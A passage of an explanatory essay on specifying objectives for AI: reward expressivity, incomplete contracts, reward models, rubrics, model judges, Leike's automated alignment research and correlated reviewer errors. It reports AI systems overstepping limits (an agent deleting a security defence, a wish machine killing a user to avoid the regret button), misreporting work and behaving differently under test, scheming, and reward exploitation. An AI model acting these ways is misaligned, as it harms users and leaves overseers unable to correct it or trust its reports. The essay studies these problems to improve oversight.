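Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose the direction. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments and found that, in nearly every setting, some of the sets matched no reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a reward function can express three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and risk-averse tasks.

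Giving the machine a memory solves the two-room problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, the developer can simply reward pressing a different one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this repair extends. They start from the standard axioms of rational choice, which guarantee that a person's preferences over histories can be represented by a utility function u. The reward for a step t after a history h can then be the amount by which the step raises utility:

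r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the machine maximises what the person wants. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two buttons, there are about a million possible sequences of 20 presses, and Bowling and colleagues note that a machine with limited memory might not be able to compute such a reward.

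Another repair is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that setting a minimum for each reward can pick out almost any set of acceptable policies. In the two-room task, one reward could count the rooms where the machine presses button 1 and another could count the rooms where it presses button 2, with each count required to be at least one.

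These results give only limited support to the view that real goals resist specification. The goal "press different buttons" takes one line of code to write, and a verifier with access to both presses can check it immediately. The obstacle is the form of the reward, and it mostly disappears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program usually scores a complete attempt. The axioms that Bowling and colleagues use set a harder condition, because they require a person to be able to compare every pair of possible histories. The person may be indifferent between two histories but must have a view on how they compare. Bowling and colleagues cite justice and mercy as virtues that philosophers have considered incomparable.

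### Why people leave things out

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades, because written contracts also leave out conditions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not intend the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten, even though the contract looks complete without these exceptions.

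Some gaps in contracts are oversights, since nobody can foresee every circumstance. Parties leave other gaps deliberately. Thinking through an unlikely event and drafting a clause for it may not be worth the effort, or a court may be unable to verify whether a party had kept to the clause. The parties may also expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to the rewards that developers write for AI systems, and conclude that errors in these rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

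Incomplete contracts between people still work fairly well, because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot with the same written reward and no other guidance has no reason to avoid the vase. Software projects have unwritten expectations too, and their maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test.

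A general rule such as "change as little as possible" would not replace these customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. They also imagine that the vase is sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Whether the robot may break the vase depends on what the people involved need and believe, which no rule about vases includes.

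Gaps also arise when part of a goal is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Creative problem-solving is harder to measure than test scores, and a teacher with a strong incentive to raise scores may spend less time on it. A fixed salary can then be better than a bonus. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should sometimes weaken or remove a reward for something measurable to protect something that can't be measured.

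Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this concern to society in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". Machine learning finds what works by trial and error, so it is most useful for measurable goals. Christiano expects machines to improve faster at those goals than at the underlying goals they stand in for. Machines might become better at persuading people than at helping them discover what is true, or better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. His concern applies to proxies in general, and would remain even if each developer wrote down everything that anyone could measure.

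Sometimes part of a goal is unstated because nobody has decided it yet. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction, which estimates what will happen, from judgement, which they define as working out what the possible outcomes are worth. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella makes sense if getting wet is more than about 3.3 times as bad as carrying the umbrella. A better forecast can improve the 30% estimate, but the walker still has to decide how bad it is to get wet.

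This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of judgement, which also covers recognising good work, but it explains why specifications so often stay incomplete. A full specification would assign a value to every outcome the optimiser might produce, and people usually work out values only for the outcomes they expect to face. A strong optimiser finds outcomes that nobody expected, so it is more likely to reach ones without an assigned value.

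### How much a person still has to say

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a formula for the effort of specifying a task to an AI agent. The model divides the task into E separate decisions. I(T) is the total intent in the task, measured in bits, meaning the information needed to settle every decision as the person would want. The agent can infer M bits of this from what it already knows, and the person has to supply the rest:

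H_spec = I(T) − M ≈ νE,

where ν is the share of decisions on which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. If a task has 1,000 decisions and ν is 0.1, the person has to settle about 100 of them. If the task doubles in size and ν stays the same, the person has to settle 200. Majumdar's reliability ceiling also measures missing information, but it counts what a request tells the machine, whereas Liang's M counts what the machine knows before anyone asks.

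Liang argues that the effort of checking the work, correcting it and dividing it into parts also grows in proportion to the task. A better agent reduces the human effort per decision, but twice the work still needs about twice the effort. The argument depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions |
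| Each decision is either routine or novel, and a constant share is novel | The line blurs, but every decision still has some chance of needing a person |
| Someone must inspect the output | Tests or proofs can replace most of the inspection, but a person still has to say what is wanted |
| The person knows what they want from the start | They may discover it by reacting to results, which keeps them involved throughout |
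| The agent does not learn during the task | It needs fewer answers as it goes, so effort can grow much more slowly than the task |

Liang acknowledges that proportional growth follows almost directly from these assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same model, so they do not test this result independently. The result depends especially on the assumption about learning. If an agent's chance of needing help on its t-th decision were 1/t, a person would settle, on average, only about 7.5 of the first 1,000 decisions and 8.2 of the first 2,000. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail.

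It is also doubtful that these preferences are independent. A programmer who tells an agent to follow a project's existing conventions settles hundreds of small decisions in one sentence. Liang replies that such instructions shorten the description of a goal without reducing the number of preferences behind it. That may be true, but the person does not have to state preferences that the agent can work out from the description.

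The model is more persuasive about how owners discover constraints. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal is short and easy to check, but the owner might object to an app that is barely legal, collapses after six months, or serves a market the owner cannot support. Owners may not know they have these preferences until they see a proposal that violates them. Simon's architect discovers requirements in the same way. Liang concludes that objectives with no such hidden preferences are rarer than people discussing AI usually suppose. The example makes this plausible, but the model does not measure how rare they are.

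### Stopping early, correcting and inferring

Russell's argument assumes that the optimiser is strong, that its written objective stays fixed and that nothing else guides it. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

Some argue that weak optimisation does little harm because the optimiser will not push variables to extremes. An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that Russell's claim is less obvious if the variables need only take plausible values. The budget example supports this, since taking the first nine units from each omitted good lowers the true value very little. Optimising a proxy can even help at first. If the system starts with 10 units in each measured good and 40 in each omitted one, the true value is 19.0, and shifting resources towards the measured goods raises it to 20 before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell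 find a similar rise and fall in their content recommender.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. The score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall, so someone who has forgotten what the objective leaves out cannot tell from the score that anything is wrong. Stopping early also gives up part of what makes optimisation attractive, because a search that stays close to familiar solutions is less likely to find surprising strategies like AlphaGo's.

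A small error in the objective can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. A slightly wrong reward function also rewards the agent for reaching an intermediate stage that is useful only as a step towards the goal. By staying at that stage, the agent can earn an average of M/20 per step. If each trip to the goal and back takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns only about M/1,000 per step. An agent that maximises the wrong reward will therefore never leave the intermediate stage, much as a company might keep raising money and never build its product.

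People who propose adding constraints as they surface argue that the objective need not stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in an extended version of their model, where a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and can change the objective or switch the machine off. In the worst case, the machine destroys a great deal of an attribute the objective leaves out for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, the person can keep improving the outcome by telling it, at each stage, to optimise the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. This stops working once the attributes that matter most are equally worth improving.

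Corrections of this kind require someone to notice the problem while there is still time to act. That is realistic for a web application if the team can restore the previous version, but much less so for a housing policy whose effects take ten years to appear. Russell and Norvig make the same distinction between a laboratory or simulator, where developers can reset the system, fix the objective and try again, and deployment, where the mistake has real consequences.

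A strong optimiser could also interfere with the correction itself. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a wish-granting machine with a "regret button", and its objective heavily penalises pressing the button. A user who regrets his wish reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it. This outcome still satisfies the machine's objective, which uses an unpressed button as a proxy for a satisfied user.

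The newest reply is that models trained on human text already know many of the constraints that people leave out, so the written objective is not their only guide. The forum post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. This is a serious objection to the older examples, because a language model has read many descriptions of people moving furniture and can say, without being told, that the vase should not be broken. In Liang's formula, such knowledge increases M and leaves less for the person to specify.

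However, a model can know about a constraint and still violate it. The coding agent that deleted a security defence had explicit instructions to keep it. Training can make this problem worse, because a verifier that omits a constraint rewards solutions that violate it as much as those that respect it. Text written by people also records their disagreements, so a robot could learn from it what different groups think about sacred vases without learning whose view should prevail. Experiments are needed to measure how often models infer and respect constraints that users leave unstated.

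Russell accepts that specifications will be incomplete, and in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) he argues that machines should therefore be designed to be uncertain about what people want. Russell and Norvig explain that such a machine has reason to act cautiously, ask permission and learn from people's choices. They also report that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off only if it is uncertain about their objective. Learning from people's choices would let a machine discover constraints that nobody had written down, but Russell and Norvig acknowledge that people may not have consistent preferences for it to learn, either individually or as a group.

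## The view that human judgement can be turned into a score

Russell proposes that machines learn what people want from the choices people make. AI developers already use a simpler version of this idea. People can often recognise good work without being able to define what makes it good, so developers collect their judgements, fit a model that predicts new ones, and optimise for the predicted judgements. The collected judgements take the place of a complete written specification.

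Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of the main advocates of this view. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that users understand their own goals only implicitly. They assume that a machine can learn these goals from examples, much as machines have learned to tell cats from dogs without a written definition. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, people can train a machine to do work they could not do themselves.

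### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike proposed placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisp task as one where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. It is harder to specify what makes an answer good on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, and reasonable experts may disagree.

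Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write rules for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, because people can give a reliable training signal for it. Leike's view fits these tasks best, since they lack only a written rule, and enough examples can replace it.

A single job can also include both kinds of task. For the web application, running the tests is crisp, but judging whether the next programmer can follow the code is fuzzy.

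In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argues that evaluation is usually easier than generation. The argument draws on the belief that P and NP differ and on everyday life, where spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one.

Evaluating a result is sometimes no easier than producing it. Signing your name, for example, is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. Answering a yes-or-no question can be as easy as judging the answer, so Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

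Some of the everyday examples support this view better than others. A match has written rules and a referee, so judging who won is closer to a crisp task. Shoppers are the best authority on whether they like a phone, but not on whether its battery will last five years. Leike himself doubts that anyone has a good system for judging economic policies.

### Scores from comparisons

Developers have several ways to turn judgement into a score, and each asks something different of people.

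| Method | What people supply | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Choices between pairs of results | Predicts which results people would prefer |
| Rubric | Criteria and their weights | Decides whether a result meets each criterion |
| Reference probability | One good answer to each question | Measures how likely a line of reasoning makes that answer |
| Search guided by a model judge | A request in ordinary language | Writes the criteria, grades the results and revises them |

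To build a reward model, developers usually ask people which of two results is better. People are generally poor at giving numerical rewards directly, as Leike and colleagues note, partly because the marks they give depend on how the machine has been behaving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the prevalent way to turn such choices into scores. It gives each result a score, r. In the form that *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

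P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose ten readers compare two summaries and eight prefer A to B. The formula gives 80% when A's score is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's. If eight out of ten also prefer B to a third summary, C, then A's score is 2.77 higher than C's. Although nobody has compared A with C, the formula predicts that 94% of readers would prefer A.

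In practice the reward model is a neural network that takes a result as input and outputs a score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes the usual way to train it. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is 0.22 if p was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average penalty. The network can then score results that no person has seen, so developers can use it in reinforcement learning where RLVR would use a verifier.

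Comparisons can be cheap to collect. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimates that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. That is less than four seconds per comparison, which is realistic when people are watching short clips of a machine's behaviour. If people spent ten minutes on each comparison, reading two summaries and checking them against a report, 5,000 would take more than 800 hours.

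The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent enough to fit on a single scale, which Minsky also required of a device that picks the better of two attempts. If most readers prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. With equal majorities and equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score.

Another problem is that the formula treats disagreement between people like random error. An 80% majority could mean that every reader is slightly unsure, or that a fifth of readers firmly want something else. Suppose a panel of 80 tenants and 20 homeowners compares two housing policies, and each group votes as a block. The tenants' choice will score 1.39 higher than the homeowners' choice, but 1.39 lower if the panel has 20 tenants and 80 homeowners. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of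 whose preferences a machine should follow. Whoever chooses the panel therefore makes much of the political decision before a reward model scores the policies.

### Grading with a rubric

With a rubric, people give their reasons instead of their choices. Suppose a council publishes a report on a six-week trial of a bus lane. Buses ran 12% faster, but the trial took place during the school holidays, when traffic is lighter, and the council warns in the report that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the lane. It recommends a longer trial.

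A developer wants an AI model to write a good summary of this report, and defines "good" by five weighted criteria. A second model checks each summary against them.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main result | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains only figures that match the report | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a limitation of the trial | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| States the recommendation | 15 | Yes | Yes |
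| Is no longer than 150 words | 10 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **100** | **100** | **90** |

The limitation in summary A is that a counter at one bus stop failed for a day. Summary B explains the problem with the school holidays, which brings it to 170 words. A gets the higher score, but someone who reads only A will probably conclude that the lane made buses 12% faster. No criterion covers this fault, because the rubric requires a limitation but not the one that matters.

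The developer could change the third criterion to "mentions that the trial took place during the school holidays". A model could check that easily, but the criterion would work for only one report, and somebody would have to read and understand that report to write the criterion. "Mentions the most important limitation" would work for any report, but the grading model would have to decide which limitation is most important. Someone or something has to make that judgement in both cases, and the wording of the rubric determines who makes it and when.

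*Benchmarking real work* (2026) suggests an easier way to produce good criteria for software. Before an engineer starts a job, the team saves a copy of the code and a rough description of the task. After the engineer finishes, an AI model turns the description into a precise specification and a set of conditions for a model judge. Because the engineer has just done the work, checking those conditions takes much less effort than grading the task from scratch.

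### The probability of a reference answer

Some questions have a known answer that a person can word in many ways. A verifier based on fixed rules would have to recognise every acceptable wording. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid this by using the probabilities that a language model gives to words. Their training program rewards an attempt in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer.
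2. The program removes the answer and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. It finds the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and takes the average.
4. It subtracts the average for the same reference answer without any reasoning, and sets the reward to zero if the result is negative.

The reward is therefore the amount by which the reasoning made the reference answer more likely. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one attempt at reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The averages are about 0.54 and 0.55. If the average without reasoning is 0.40, the rewards are about 0.14 and 0.15.

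Averaging the probabilities prevents one token from dominating the reward. Yu and colleagues considered multiplying them, the usual way to find how likely a whole sentence is, but the second product is five times the first even though only one token has changed. A token may be unlikely just because the model would have chosen a synonym.

Averaging can also hide an important mistake. Suppose the reference answer is "The treatment does not reduce deaths". Reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion makes "not" unlikely but may barely change the probability of the other words, so the average falls only a little. Training compares several attempts at the same question, so a small difference can still favour the right reasoning, but random variation can outweigh a small difference more easily than a large one.

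People supply a reference answer, and the method automates the comparison with it. This works better for science questions with one correct answer than for summaries, because two excellent summaries may share few words. The method also lacks an independent judge, because the model being trained supplies the probabilities that determine its reward.

### Model judges in a search

AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve a solution by making variants of it and keeping the best, but they need a program to score the variants. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that program with a language model. A person supplies only a request, such as a description of a chart.

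One AI model splits the request into yes-or-no requirements. The vague question "Is this chart good?" becomes specific ones, such as "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?" A second model, the creator, produces several candidates (four in the main experiments). A third, the judge, checks each candidate against every requirement and writes comments on its faults. The candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets.

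The system then keeps the better half of the candidates. The creator revises them using the judge's comments, and the revised versions replace the weaker half. The comments are useful because the creator cannot work out what to fix from a score of 60% alone. The best candidates also pass into the next round unchanged, so they are not lost if a revision is bad. The experiments ran this cycle for three rounds.

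Zhao and colleagues describe their approach as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". The search changes the candidates, not the models, so a user can apply it to a single job without training anything. They recognise that candidates might fit the judge's biases better instead of improving, and they expect narrow questions to make the judge's verdicts more stable.

Stable verdicts do not make up for a missing criterion. If the first model split the bus-lane request into the five criteria above, the judge could apply them perfectly and the search would still favour summaries like A. A person writing a rubric has a chance to notice what is missing, but when a model writes it, that chance arises only if someone reads the requirements or the finished summary.

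### Making alignment research measurable

Leike applies this view most ambitiously to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He wants AI systems to do much of this research, and argued in the 2023 talk that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Later that year, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he told Daniel Filan that a person training such a system would not need to wait years to see whether a project succeeded, and could instead reward a proposed research direction for looking better than any they would have thought of.

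By January 2026 Leike was arguing, in *Alignment is not solved*, that researchers had found ways to measure progress in many parts of the field. One of the measures is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. It shows how well a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor. Researchers first measure the accuracy of a weak model, W. They train a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy, S. Finally they train a copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gives the best accuracy they could expect, C. Then

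PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the strong model gets 75% after learning from it, and the copy gets 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with a supervisor that made no mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise a machine more capable than they are.

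A computer can calculate PGR, so AI agents can search for training methods that raise it, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have done. But calculating C requires correct answers, so researchers can measure PGR only on tasks that people can already grade. A method with a high PGR will help on fuzzy tasks only if its success carries over to them, and PGR does not measure whether it does.

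In automated auditing, the other main measure, one model tries to make a target model misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. Researchers give the auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or an imminent shutdown that the target can prevent only by harming people. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far, and says it has guided Anthropic's work on its models.

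An audit can find only the kinds of misbehaviour that its scenarios provoke and its judge recognises. A model may also behave better if it detects a test, although Leike's best guess is that this effect was small compared with the improvement audits recorded during 2025. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) disputes the common belief that current models are well aligned. It describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This evidence comes from one researcher's experience, but it suggests that a model could do well in dramatic scenarios and still be unreliable in ordinary work.

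For some areas without a measure, Leike proposes that researchers write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to exploit. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. Its best guess at the reason is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, which would leave its techniques little to improve. In April 2026 Leike wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste, a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing.

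Leike does not think this defeats the plan. AI systems without much taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. Even if taste never became automatic, he argues, automating the engineering would let researchers do far more, because decisions based on taste take up only a small part of their time. But a decision can be important even if it takes little time. A researcher may need only an hour to decide that an experiment measures the wrong thing, and that decision can determine whether months of automated work are useful.

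### A learned score is still a proxy

The main objection to this view is that an optimiser maximises the score and not the judgement behind it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the learned reward function as a surrogate for the true reward, and says developers tacitly assume that both lead to the same best behaviour. It also points out that developers fit the function to predict people's choices between results, but then use it to train a machine that searches for high-scoring ones. A reward model that correctly predicts 95% of choices between ordinary summaries may still be wrong about the unusual summaries it scores highest.

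*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification* distinguishes two possible sources of error in a reward model. The model can rely on features that do not affect what people want, or it can be unable to observe features that do. For example, if readers prefer summaries that explain the important limitations, and those summaries tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length. If readers check the figures against the report but the model receives only the summary, it cannot reliably determine whether the figures are right.

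A reward model can therefore omit a constraint, just as a written objective can. The omission is harder to find because a neural network, unlike the bus-lane rubric, has no list of criteria that someone could check for gaps. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the danger, calling a machine's exploitation of errors in its reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

Supporters of this view reply that people can revise a learned score as its faults appear. Any loophole stays open if developers freeze the reward model before training the machine, but if they keep collecting verdicts during training, people can mark down what the machine has started to produce, and developers can use those verdicts in the next version of the reward model. A reader who notices that the highest-scoring summaries all mention trivial limitations can choose B over A in a new comparison, or rewrite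 the criterion in the rubric.

This is an advantage over writing the whole objective in advance, because people only have to recognise a fault, not foresee it. The owner of Liang's imaginary app could reject a barely legal proposal without having thought of a rule against one.

Leike and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, as long as the reward can depend on the machine's whole history. But they acknowledge that this does not show anyone could learn such a reward from a realistic number of verdicts.

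Revision also requires people to see the fault, which gets harder as the work gets longer or more technical. Leike expects ordinary human feedback to fail at that point, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the machine is doing. He favours scalable oversight, a group of techniques in which AI systems help people evaluate difficult work. For example, someone judging a novel written by AI could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People could train each assistant with its own reward model, since its task is simpler than writing the novel.

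The assistants' tasks must together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects one aspect of the work, the machine may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction, as Russell expects an optimiser to do with a variable that its objective omits. They suggest having another AI system look for gaps in the list of tasks. They leave open whether mistakes would shrink or accumulate as one layer of assistants helps to train the next.

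Researchers can at least test whether an assistant helps. In the 2023 talk, Leike recommends taking a real answer and adding a subtle flaw. Evaluators see either the original or the flawed version at random, some with an assistant and some without, and try to find the flaw. The test needs no complete definition of a good answer, because the researchers know they made one version worse. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that survive optimisation, and for some tasks people's verdicts may be unreliable even with help.

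## The view that some tasks defeat human judges as well

Collecting more verdicts helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 101 reviewers vote on whether an experiment is sound. If each has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the experiment has a flaw that most reviewers overlook, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to make the same mistake.

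Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for a task that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph also lacks clear criteria, but people can do it reliably. Referring a hard-to-supervise task to a person avoids the incomplete specification but makes the result depend on unreliable judgement.

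Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the plan to have AI systems do much of alignment research. Before releasing a new system, developers would need an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research never try to sabotage it. People would still have to interpret proxies and combine evidence, and they do both badly.

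### Interpreting a proxy

Developers cannot safely put a new system in charge of something dangerous and wait to see whether it causes harm. Instead, they test whether it answers questions honestly, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or experiment on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much these results reveal about the new system's behaviour after release.

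Suppose a model answers honestly on 990 of 1,000 test questions. A program can count the answers, and the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. With 100,000 questions, it would be about 0.03. But no number of such questions would show what the model would do during a month of unsupervised work in which lying would help it finish.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use cholesterol as a proxy for health, but they can follow patients for years to find out how well it predicts heart disease. Nobody has that kind of data for AI systems more capable than people.

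Developers could try to avoid the problem by training an AI system on an easier task and hoping that the skill carries over to the harder one. For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the system will learn to predict bad measurements. Developers also cannot check whether the skill has carried over unless they can already judge the harder task.

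### Combining evidence that can fail together

Suppose three AI reviewers check each repair to a web application, and each misses 10% of security holes. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of holes (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same holes, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and 10% of holes still go undetected.

Even a small shared blind spot makes a hole more than ten times as likely to get past all three reviewers as it would be if their misses were independent. In the middle row of the table, all three reviewers miss the same 1% of holes and miss others independently, so that each reviewer misses 10% in total. The last column assumes that one repair in five has a hole and that the reviewers never reject a sound repair.

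| How the misses are related | Chance that all three miss a hole | Chance that an approved repair has a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% of holes are invisible to all three | 1.1% | 1 in 370 |
| Always the same holes | 10% | 1 in 41 |

Each reviewer has the same record in every row, so testing them individually cannot show which row applies. The team would need to test the reviewers on a set of known holes and count how often they miss the same ones.

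Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten can fail, even though each paper is correct given its assumptions. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal this dependence. For example, when someone tosses two coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

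Relationships between errors can also change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages using data from years in which house prices had risen. When prices fell, defaults that had looked largely unrelated happened together.

Using AI models from different companies provides less independence than it might seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

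(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging forecasts from three models with a correlation of 0.77 would remove 15% of the variance, while averaging forecasts from three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%. The comparison is approximate because the human range comes from separate research.

Voting among models has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike.

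### Why machine errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also share assumptions and make systematic mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in machine-produced research could be harder to find.

One concern is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then eliminates the obvious mistakes, reviewers catch only 2 of the remaining 20. The research has improved, because the number of missed mistakes has fallen from 26 to 18, but the share of mistakes that get past review has risen from 26% to 90%. The number missed could also rise if training teaches the model new ways to make mistakes look right.

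AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to check for them. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system doing research tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, it can infer that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it.

Other errors may lie in arguments that people cannot follow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say that something was wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that if the flaw were real, someone could point it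 out. Barnes's team had found and fixed earlier problems with the debates, but could not fix this one.

That result is a problem for scalable oversight. An AI assistant can help a human judge by finding a flaw, but may be unable to find every flaw in another AI system's argument. Bowkis and colleagues add that dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions leaves some that still need judgement, and that existing methods do not cover how to combine answers whose errors are related.

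The quantity of research could make this worse, because reviewers would have less time for each result. AI systems may also start to invent the measures that other AI systems optimise, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every project that used it.

People who know that machine-produced research is unreliable might give it less weight. They could treat a thousand AI-written papers like ten written by people, and the main problem would then be wasted effort instead of false confidence. But they would have to know how much less weight to give the papers, which depends on how many share the same error.

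### When the decisive test is unsafe

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues attribute physics' success to repeated correction, which does not require any individual to have good judgement. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

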